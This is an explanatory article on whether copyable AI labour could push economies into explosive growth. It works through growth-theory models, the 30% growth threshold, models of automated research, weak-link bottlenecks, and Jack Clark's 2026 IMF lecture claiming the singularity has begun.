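# Economic singularity from copyable labour: how to tell whether it has begun

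## What an economic singularity is and why copying labour could cause one

An economic singularity is a point in the development of information technology and AI after which economic growth rises rapidly. The economist William Nordhaus named the idea and proposed six tests for whether an economy is approaching one. The leading candidate cause is copyable labour, which is work that machines do using a trained skill. The machines' owner can duplicate that skill for the cost of the hardware and power that another copy needs.

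Growth figures alone may not show whether copyable labour has begun to change how economies grow, because an ordinary good decade and the opening years of a singularity can produce much the same figures. Telling them apart requires knowing what growth consists of and which part of it copying would alter.

On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok. The text, published in his newsletter *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026), includes the sentence "The singularity is here." In a later issue, *Import AI 482*, Clark again writes of a singularity "which has already begun". He takes the word from the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and our existing models stop working. Vinge's claim is about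 the speed of science and technology, so turning it into a claim about the economy requires some growth theory.

### What has limited growth so far

Economists describe output with a production function, a rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A standard one is

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other things people have made in order to make more) and L is labour, the hours people work. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly output responds to capital. In competitive markets it also equals the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of what growth theory implies about advanced AI, put that share at roughly a third across the developed world, so α = 1/3 is a fair working value. A is total factor productivity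 (TFP), which rises when the same machines and the same hours yield more. Nobody observes A directly. Statisticians take the growth of output, subtract what growth in capital and labour accounts for, and call the remainder TFP growth:

growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1−α) × growth of L

Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but increasing capital alone raises output by much less. With α = 1/3, an economy that builds eight times as many machines for the same workforce gets only twice the output. Output per machine falls to a quarter of its earlier level, so a constant saving rate adds new machines at a quarter of the old rate relative to the stock. Machines still wear out at the same rate, so growth from adding capital alone fades out.

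Even this overstates how much extra capital can add to output. The formula sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly the mix of two inputs responds to their relative price, at exactly one. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates for capital and labour that fall below one. With an elasticity below one, extra machines can raise output only up to a limit, because once workers have all the machines they can use, another adds almost nothing.

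So growth per person has had to come from technology, and the number of people limits that too, because people do the research. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) explains the steady growth of the past century or so as a balance between a rising number of researchers and ideas that get harder to find. In models of this kind, which economists call semi-endogenous, the scarcity of people limits both production and research. People stay scarce because richer economies use their output to build more capital but, since the late nineteenth century, have not responded to growth by raising more workers.

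### What copying changes

Clark opened the lecture by saying that he is a human being, that "There is one of me", and that he had needed almost 40 years to build up the experience to give it. He later asked what would happen if hundreds or thousands of copies of him could run at once, with new ones appearing instantly. He said that training a small cohort of new researchers in a field might take 10 or 15 years and millions of dollars, whereas any number of AI systems can appear given enough computing capacity.

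Society has to pay to train every new person, whereas a developer pays to train a model only once. If training costs F and running one copy costs c, then n copies cost F/n + c each, and F/n approaches zero as n grows. For example, a $1 billion training run comes to $1,000 per copy if a million copies run. Each copy still costs c for hardware and power, but an economy can produce more of both. The supply of copyable labour can therefore grow as fast as its owners can add chips and electricity, which is much faster than anyone can raise and educate children.

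To see what this does to growth, let machines stand in for workers in the formula. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later version of their survey, use a model in which a fraction z of capital serves as ordinary equipment and the rest as machine workers, each unit of which does the work of θ people:

Y = A·(zK)^α·(L + θ(1−z)K)^(1−α)

At first capital is scarce, labour is cheap, and nobody builds machine workers. As wages rise, a point comes at which they pay for themselves. That point arrives even if machine workers never get any cheaper, so long as it is possible to build them at some price. After that the owners of capital keep equipment and machine workers in balance, and as the stock grows the human term L becomes small next to the machine term. What is left is close to

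Y = c·A·K

where c is now a constant that depends on α and θ. The exponent on capital has gone from one third to one. Eight times the capital now yields eight times the output, each machine yields as much as before, and saving adds new machines at an undiminished pace. Capital growth settles at s·c·A − δ, where s is the share of output that people save and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Nothing in that expression depends on the number of people. If A also keeps rising, so does the growth rate.

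Trammell and Korinek find that this result holds under most standard changes to the model. It would break two patterns that industrial countries have shown since the economist Nicholas Kaldor described them in 1957: roughly constant growth of output per person, and a roughly constant labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers. A rough first sign would therefore be growth speeding up while the labour share falls. The two changes matter in combination because either can happen alone for more ordinary reasons.

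The result depends on the assumption that a machine worker can do everything a human worker does. If some necessary tasks still need people, or something else that stays scarce, the exponent on capital stays below one and the old limit returns at a higher level of output. Clark accepts a version of this argument. He told the IMF audience that the world has too few laboratories, and too few scientists to oversee the work of a billion virtual researchers, and that proposing many new drugs is of little use if only a handful can be tested.

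### A higher level, a higher rate, and a rate that keeps rising

People use "singularity" and "transformation" for at least three different outcomes, which call for different evidence.

The mildest is a one-off rise in the level of output. Suppose machines double the effective supply of labour once and then stop improving. In the first formula, output rises by about 59% at once and by a total of 100% after capital has caught up, and then growth returns to its old rate. If the doubling of output is spread over twenty years, it adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth during that period, raising a 2% rate to more than 5%. Most people living through that would wrongly conclude that the growth regime had changed.

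A permanently higher growth rate is a bigger change. Trammell and Korinek's example is the Industrial Revolution, which took world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. Growth in the Y = c·A·K economy with constant technology also rises to a new rate and stays there.

In the strongest outcome, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek distinguish two cases. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite on every date. An example is Y = c·A·K with improving technology, where the stock of robots doubles in one year, triples in the next, and so on. In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. This happens, for example, if the growth rate is proportional to output. If such an economy starts out growing at 2% a year, the first doubling takes 25 years. Growth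 is then 4%, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years, the one after that takes 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that no physical economy reaches infinite output. They treat both explosions as paths that an economy might follow for a while, until land, energy or some other limit takes hold. In the Type II example, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% in the first ten years, and output is then about 2% higher than it would have been on the ordinary path. Revisions to national accounts can be that large, so figures for total output distinguish the three outcomes late, if at all. An observer who wants to know sooner has to look at what machine labour costs, what it can do, who receives the income, and whether capital still needs people to reproduce itself.

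An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years. In its most extreme scenario, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has US growth reaching 15.4% a year by 2030, a rate at which the economy would double in about 4.8 years. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives 4.5 years, which matches continuous rather than yearly compounding. At 30% a year, an economy doubles in about 2.6 years.

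### Where the 30% threshold comes from

Davidson, writing for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, defined explosive growth as growth of world output above 30% a year and asked how likely it was by 2100. In the long-run data Davidson used, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. A naive extrapolation of this pattern has growth reaching 30% within a few decades. A simple curve that fits the data back to 10,000 BCE reaches infinite output by 2047, which would be a Type II explosion.

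Davidson attributes the earlier acceleration in growth to a feedback loop in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880 because families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, and growth stopped accelerating. If AI systems can replace people in both production and research, the loop starts again, because more output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas.

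The record since the loop broke is evidence against this. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the computer arrived. In the survey of experts that Davidson consulted, every respondent thought it 90% likely that average growth per person to 2100 would stay below 5%. Davidson discounts the survey somewhat because nobody had shown the respondents the longer record or asked them about explosive growth, and most did not consider long-run forecasting their speciality. But he grants that the recent data are better than the ancient data and should count for more in near-term forecasts. He concludes that explosive growth this century is "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation is plausible too.

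That seems about right for what history alone can support. Three dates on a curve are weak evidence, and the argument rests mainly on whether machines can replace people in the feedback loop. The 30% growth threshold is also more useful for defining the end state than for warning that it is coming, since growth in the Type II example above does not reach 30% until year 47 of 50.

### What Clark offers as evidence

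Most of the evidence in Clark's lecture concerns what AI systems can do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many fields, the best score rose from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7% in October 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it rose from 2% to 94% in about two years. An OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics and found errors in the experts' own answers. Inside Anthropic, researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) objects that such scores measure performance on particular tests, not economy-wide gains. This is a fair objection, but the scores are still relevant to whether machines can replace people in research.

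The lecture's only economic number is that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI systems can do a broad range of tasks on their own and spread quickly. This comes from the extreme scenario mentioned earlier, which its economists call neither a prediction nor a probability. Their model leaves out the feedback from research to further automation that a singularity would require. The scenario's 15.4% growth rate is also only about half of Davidson's threshold, and it covers just one country.

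Clark did not say what value of any economic statistic would confirm the claim or count against it. He came closest to a criterion in a later issue of the newsletter, where he called a massive acceleration in scientific advances attributable to AI one of the hallmarks of the singularity, but he did not say how large the acceleration would have to be or how to attribute it to AI. In *Bangkok*, an interview for the IMF's magazine, Bhatt asked him what policymakers were most likely to underestimate. Clark said it was how quickly AI affects prices, and pointed to more expensive memory chips and personal computers. He added that if he were finance minister of a low-income country, he would set aside a small amount of money to measure labour markets and find out which changes were due to AI.

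## What models of automated research predict

If the owner of a machine accountant copies it, the copies only do more accounting. If an AI lab copies a machine researcher, the copies can find ways to run more researchers on the same chips. The number of researchers can then grow without new hardware, whereas in the Y = c·A·K economy every additional machine worker had to be funded by saving. Whether this growth speeds up or fades depends on whether the extra researchers make up for the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

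### The threshold for an explosion

Let A now stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a unit of computing power yields. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. With E for research effort, it reads

Ȧ = δ·A^(1−β)·E^λ

Ȧ is the speed at which efficiency improves, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one and reflects duplication and crowding among researchers. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β reflects how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, a system already four times as efficient improves at half the percentage rate for the same effort.

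With a fixed number of human researchers, E stays constant and growth in A slows down indefinitely. Once AI systems do all the research, effort equals computing power C times efficiency A. Putting C·A in place of E gives

Ȧ = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, the growth rate of efficiency, g = Ȧ/A, is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ exceeds β, every improvement raises the growth rate. If λ equals β, efficiency grows exponentially, and if λ is less than β, the growth rate falls as efficiency improves.

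The date of the explosion follows in one more step. Because g is proportional to A^(λ−β), the growth rate itself grows at the rate (λ−β)·g. Solving that equation from a starting growth rate g₀ gives

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (λ−β)·g₀·t)

The denominator reaches zero, and efficiency becomes infinite, at time 1/((λ−β)·g₀). Suppose λ−β is 0.1 and g₀ is 0.5 a year, so efficiency is rising by about 65% a year when AI takes over the research. Efficiency then becomes infinite after 20 years. If λ−β is 0.3 and g₀ is 1.0 a year, it does so after 3.3 years.

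The two cases also differ in how much improvement they need before the acceleration is noticeable. In the 20-year case, efficiency must rise about a thousandfold before the growth rate doubles, while in the 3.3-year case a tenfold rise is enough. If software could improve only a hundredfold, the growth rate would rise by less than 60% in the slower case before improvement ran out, and would roughly quadruple in the faster one. So a lab could be above the threshold and still see only a modest speed-up.

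### Where the approach comes from

Computer scientists wrote down equations of this kind early. Ord traces them to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999, who both modelled AI workers speeding up the improvement of computer chips. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, brought the idea into growth economics. They treat research as a set of tasks, each of which capital can do once someone has automated it. When capital can do them all, ideas follow

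Ȧ = K·A^φ

where A is technology in the economy as a whole, K is capital, and φ corresponds to 1−β. Better ideas raise output, saving turns some of the output into capital, and the capital does more research. To show what follows, Aghion and colleagues replace K with A, which gives Ȧ = A^(1+φ). Output then becomes infinite at time 1/(φ·A₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting level of technology. This is the same blow-up time as before, since A₀^φ is the starting growth rate and φ equals λ−β when λ is one.

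The result changes if people still have to do some of the research. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, the human tasks limit how fast research can go. A single round of automation then raises the level of technology without changing its long-run growth rate. If automation takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth settles at a higher rate because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, but it does not explode.

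With an elasticity of exactly one, growth can explode even though people still do part of the work. In one of the chapter's examples, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and φ is one half. Growth then explodes if output is proportional to A raised to any power above one half. An annotated copy of the chapter on Charles Jones's website marks the last step of the published proof as wrong, but it credits the economist Philip Trammell with a correct proof, so the result still holds.

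Aghion and colleagues also describe how rapid innovation could undermine itself. Suppose each invention has one stage that machines can do and another that needs people. If new inventions displace old ones almost at once, nobody earns enough from an invention to pay for the human stage, and innovation tapers off.

### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models a network of research sectors in which two feedback loops work against diminishing returns. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips help software research, and better software helps chip design. In the economic loop, research raises output, and a richer economy can finance more research. Growth explodes in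 the model if the combined strength of the loops exceeds the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

A stripped-down version with three sectors shows how the loops add up. For each sector, let r be λ/β, the percentage by which its technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Let f be the share of its research tasks that machines do, and let the elasticity between tasks be one. Machine research effort depends on software, on the quality of chips and on how many chips the economy can afford. With a capital share α of one third, a 1% improvement in the technology for making ordinary goods eventually yields 1.5% more capital, including chips. So 1% more machine effort leads, by way of better technology, to a further increase of

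f·r (software) + f·r (chips) + 1.5·f·r (ordinary goods)

per cent. Growth explodes if the sum is above one. Software and chip research with r = 0.6 each would both fizzle out alone, but if machines did all the research in both, the sum would be 1.2.

Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, fully automating software research, with just 5% automation in the other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not overturn this result as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The six years start when AI does all software research, so the simulation gives no calendar date for a singularity.

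### Estimates of λ and β

When a technology grows at a steady rate, dividing its growth rate by that of research effort gives λ/β. This ratio is enough to tell which side of the threshold a sector is on, but the timing depends on the difference λ−β.

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb made the best-known measurements in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Density grew by about 35% a year over that period and research effort by about 7%, so λ/β was about 5. For the whole US economy, they estimated β at 3.1 with λ set to one, which makes λ/β about a third.

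These figures help to explain why even a little automation outside software could matter. In the three-sector condition, automating 5% of chip research contributes 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, and automating 5% of research on ordinary goods contributes about 0.02. Software would then need a ratio of about 0.73, instead of 1, to set off an explosion. The contribution from chips will be this large only if chip research keeps responding to effort as well as it did during the decades of Moore's Law.

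The estimates for software matter most, and they are less settled. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the probability that the software loop can sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%. It gives about 65% for improvements in chip technology and about 80% for the production of more chips. These figures are judgements, and they are not independent of the simulation, because the piece draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the four economists who produced the simulation.

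Aghion and colleagues cite evidence that innovation has been getting harder on average, which gives some support to a higher β. They distinguish two possible reasons. One is that people need ever longer to learn what others have already discovered, a burden that AI might escape because it could absorb far more of the literature. The other is that the easy discoveries are running out, which would limit AI as much as it limits people. Existing data do not separate the two well.

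### Many copies at once

A constant λ implies that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible. When two teams make the same discovery, the second adds no new discovery, whereas a second factory making the same robot doubles the number of robots. And no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

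Trammell therefore adds another input, parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at the same time. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents. Progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, research effort or parallelization technology. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effort, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than effort but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

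AI research has bottlenecks of this sort. Training a model involves long chains of calculations, each of which depends on the one before. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but they don't shorten any single chain. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work and combine what they learn. If β is 0.3 and growth starts at 1.0 a year, crowding that lowers λ from 0.6 to 0.4 would delay the blow-up from 3.3 years away to 10, and crowding that lowers λ to the threshold of 0.3 would prevent it entirely.

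Trammell also gives reasons why AI might do better than this. Copies can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, which could produce a large one-time gain in how many can work together. Each copy could also develop better judgement about which experiments to run, and developers could make the copies less alike so they don't all share the same blind spots. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects to forecasts of when, because researchers have barely studied how fast parallelization technology improves. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time.

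### How long each round takes

Ord also objects that, in the equations, every gain in efficiency feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a lab has to design, train and test a model before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it is three months, only 40 rounds fit into ten years. Each round adds a finite amount, so efficiency can climb steeply but stays finite.

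A true singularity requires the rounds to shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Solomonoff's example meets this condition because each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on do not meet it, because their total length has no limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of improvement can keep getting shorter indefinitely in practice. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking process could take decades. He finds it more plausible that growth starts at a steady, human speed, accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, settles at a much faster steady rate when they cannot get any shorter, and eventually levels off.

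This weakens the prediction of a singularity much more than the prediction of a large change. If AI made research ten times as fast and the gains stopped there, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the old rate. A rising growth rate also does not show that a singularity is coming, because monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% fits a curve that never becomes infinite. Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report their generation times, which would let outsiders see more directly whether the loop is getting shorter.

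### Has AI research sped up?

AI already does much of the work at the leading labs. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company wrote the code themselves from 2021 to 2023, pasted in short snippets from chatbots over the next two years, and from 2025 used coding agents that wrote and edited entire files. The almost tenfold rise in code per researcher that Clark cited in Bangkok fits this account. But code is only one input to research, so ten times as much of it speeds up progress only to the extent that experiments, computing power and good ideas keep up.

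Google DeepMind has measured its own progress more directly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the lab reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, although Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. The lab attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment.

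In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors, and links it to the lab's faster releases.

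Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs more research effort each year just to keep progress steady, and AI may now supply much of the increase. Frequent releases are also compatible with steady progress, since a lab can release the same improvement in smaller steps. An index of results is better evidence about speed than an executive's account of what caused them, but it is not conclusive. Ord points out that the same progress can look exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another, as happens when chess programs are measured by their ratings or by their odds of winning. Efficiency could therefore be accelerating even if DeepMind's index rises steadily.

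Neither statement establishes whether λ exceeds β. The simulated explosion begins when AI does all software research, and a lab where people still contribute to 88% of code changes is some way from that point. The October report is evidence that the loop was not yet dominant there, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if it were.

### From software efficiency to GDP

Ord notes that even a complete explosion in software efficiency (A) need not make any individual system more intelligent, since the equation measures only how much AI labour the same chips can supply. Even with unlimited labour, AI systems might still do badly at work whose quality nobody can check automatically, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with verifiable answers.

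GDP also depends on physical work. Aghion and colleagues model an AI that improves its own cognitive abilities without limit. If physical tasks are essential to production, the direct effect on output may be modest. For a larger effect, the AI would have to discover ways to make physical work more productive, and physical laws may limit those gains. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers became roughly 100 billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016 without any acceleration in economic growth.

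The effect on GDP also depends on how much spending goes on AI. Suppose AI services account for 2% of spending and the elasticity of substitution between them and everything else is one. A tenfold gain in their efficiency then raises output by about 5%. If they accounted for a third of spending, the same gain would more than double output.

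## Slow tasks, physical limits and delays: the case for ordinary growth

Growth could stay ordinary even if every AI achievement on Clark's list is real. Output depends on many tasks, and the ones that machines cannot do may hold back the rest. Economists call such a task a weak link. Most of the case for ordinary growth is about weak links, and the rest is about scarce materials, laws, slow adoption and a lack of customers.

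### How much a slow task holds back

Suppose output needs two tasks of equal weight, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each task that the economy performs, then

Y = 1 / (0.5/x₁ + 0.5/x₂)

If machines make the first task free, x₁ grows without limit, its term disappears, and output rises to 2·x₂. That is double the old level if the economy began with equal amounts of both tasks, and further improvement in the first task adds nothing. If tasks with 90% of the weight become free, only 0.1/x₂ remains in the denominator, and output rises tenfold from the same starting point. After that, output can grow no faster than the remaining tasks improve.

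A tenfold rise spread over ten years is still growth of about 26% a year, just short of the threshold for explosive growth. Weak links therefore limit how high output eventually goes, but growth can surge temporarily before output reaches that limit.

The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula. If s is the share of spending on the tasks that become free, and σ is the elasticity, output rises by a factor of

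(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table gives that factor for several elasticities, and the yearly growth rate if freeing 90% of tasks takes ten years.

| Elasticity | One third free | Half free | 90% free | Yearly growth, 90% over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 10 | 26% |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 8 | 1,000 | 100% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. At that value, making software free and unlimited would raise output by less than 1%, since software is only about 2% of US GDP. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth.

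The formula holds fixed the resources that go into the slow tasks. This matters for copyable labour because automation releases workers who could move to those tasks. If everyone who did the first task in the two-task economy switched to the second, x₂ would double as well and output would rise fourfold. With 90% of tasks free, the same shift would raise output a hundredfold. Real workers change occupation slowly and some never do, so the actual gain lies somewhere between the formula's result and the result if every released worker moved.

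Jones and Tonetti's best evidence for a low elasticity is that the share of US business income going to the owners of computers has fallen, even though computing became vastly cheaper and more plentiful. The share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0%. The same test would work for AI. If its price keeps falling and total spending on it shrinks as a share of GDP, weak links are limiting growth. A rising share is harder to interpret, because spending also rises for a while whenever machines take over new tasks.

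### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti first estimate how much automation has contributed to US growth since 1950. In their model, a firm gives each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper, and switches when the two cost the same. The switch itself therefore saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines get better at the task every year and people hardly do. TFP growth is then

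growth of TFP = b + capital share × m

Here m is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year, and b covers people's own improvement and everything else.

To separate b from m, they needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks, which no statistical office records. So they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, the automated share for private business as a whole was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

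Automation also concentrates the same workers on fewer tasks, which raises the productivity of labour. With an elasticity of 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% adds 1.7/(1−0.3), or about 2.4 points a year. In the data, this kind of productivity grew by 2.3% a year, so subtracting the contribution of automation leaves about −0.1% a year for b. Since TFP grew by 1.2% a year and the capital share averaged 0.35, m is about 3.6% a year. Strictly, −0.1 is an upper bound and 3.6 a lower one, and both bounds hold only if newly automated tasks used at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had frozen in 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its TFP growth since then.

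The estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate taken from ChatGPT, b rises to 1.1 and m falls to 0.1, which leaves machines with almost no advantage over people. In the January version, they called it the "key 'weak link' in our results so far". That version used an elasticity of 0.5 and put the lost growth at 134% of the total. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, attributed around half of past growth to automation. It seems safe to say that automation mattered a lot, but the size of its contribution is uncertain.

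### Why the simulated acceleration is slow

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, the resulting ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The model assumes that new ideas get harder to find at about the rate Bloom and colleagues measured, and that people get better at their own tasks by 0.5% a year.

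In the first of two simulations, machines keep improving 3.6 points a year faster than people, as they have historically. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The second simulation starts from 4.2% growth in 2020, faster than the US economy has sustained since, so its dates are better read as years after such a shift begins.

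The pace depends on a number that they call Φ, which is roughly

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / initial growth rate

Growth explodes if Φ is above one. A lower elasticity makes Φ smaller, and faster automation makes it larger. Φ is 2.06 in the computer case and 0.95 in the historical one. With the population growing at 1% a year, the historical case still eventually settles at 19% growth, but the transition takes far longer than a lifetime.

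Jones and Tonetti also compare three scenarios, in which people keep 3% of tasks permanently, lose the last one only in the infinite future, or lose them all by some date. In the historical case, GDP follows indistinguishable paths in all three for 75 years. For most of a century, an observer therefore couldn't tell from GDP whether there is a core of work that machines can never do, and would have to track which tasks have been automated.

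The results are still changing. The January version produced the often-quoted gain of 4% by 2040. Jones's May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show growth reaching 13% in the fastest case, which he now labels "Moore's Law everywhere". *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) dates that growth to 2040 and gives the elasticity by then as 0.2.

Bayesian Investor also makes the best reply to the whole approach: the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, full automation leads to the Y = c·A·K economy with improving technology, whatever the elasticity. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots around the end of the decade and growth of at least 30% by 2040, and adds that the data behind the calibration end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent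 AI. The robot date is one writer's forecast and deserves little weight, but the disagreement is indeed about when human labour will stop being a weak link. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. In the paper that goes with the slides, Jones concludes that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. If such tasks limit growth, pay for carers and electricians should rise faster than pay for office work, and their services should take a growing share of total spending.

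### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas consider more than weak links. They accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and that a textbook growth model with ordinary-looking numbers can produce explosive growth. But they consider growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely, and call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline.

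In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- Automation happens fast and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines now make.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and technology improves explosively.

They recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years has grown by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year is ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. They bet that most people would forecast much lower growth if asked how rich they expect to be. This is a good check on careless forecasts, but it adds little evidence of its own, because people judge which incomes are plausible from their experience of 2% growth.

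Moll and Imas have also bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is safer than their claim, because they could win it even if growth reached 12%.

The condition about spending is the easiest to show with arithmetic. Real GDP growth is roughly the average of each sector's growth, weighted by its share of spending. A sector with 30% of spending that grows by 50% a year adds 15 points to GDP growth. If its prices fall so far that its share drops to 5%, the same growth adds only 2.5 points. Moll and Imas expect spending to move towards messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and services that buyers want from a person. They also warn that GDP may miss part of what people gain from AI. Health could be one such gain, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) identifies it as a benefit neglected in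 debates about jobs and output.

The condition about cyber incidents applies weak-link reasoning to harm instead of growth. If every task is essential, disrupting one does damage out of proportion to its size. Jones gives the example of someone using a superhuman programming AI to hack the financial system, and thinks the harm could arrive sooner than the benefits.

Explosive research is probably unnecessary, because the Y = c·A·K economy can grow quickly without it if machine workers are cheap enough.

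### How cheap machine workers would have to be

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put a number on "cheap enough". They keep technology constant and let the economy invest in both equipment and AI workers. In their model, the growth rate is proportional to

s·c^(−0.7)

where s is the share of output that people save and c is the cost of the computing hardware and power that does one person's work. From hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, they put c at about $15,000. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if people save at least 20% of output, which is a normal rate for a Western country.

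The result depends heavily on the cost per worker. At $150,000 instead of $15,000, with the same saving rate, the formula gives growth of only 6%. The $15,000 does not include a robot body. The formula also assumes that hardware loses much less than 30% of its value each year, which may not be true of AI chips.

This rapid expansion of the workforce is one of three drivers of growth that Erdil and Besiroglu identify. The second is the feedback from output to research. Growth accelerates in their model if the exponent on capital, which here includes machine workers, plus the ratio λ/β exceeds one. With λ/β at 0.32 for the US economy, the exponent on capital must exceed 0.68, so a fixed input such as land could have an exponent of almost 0.32 without stopping the acceleration. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between land and everything else. The third driver is the temporary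 surge from automating many tasks within a few years.

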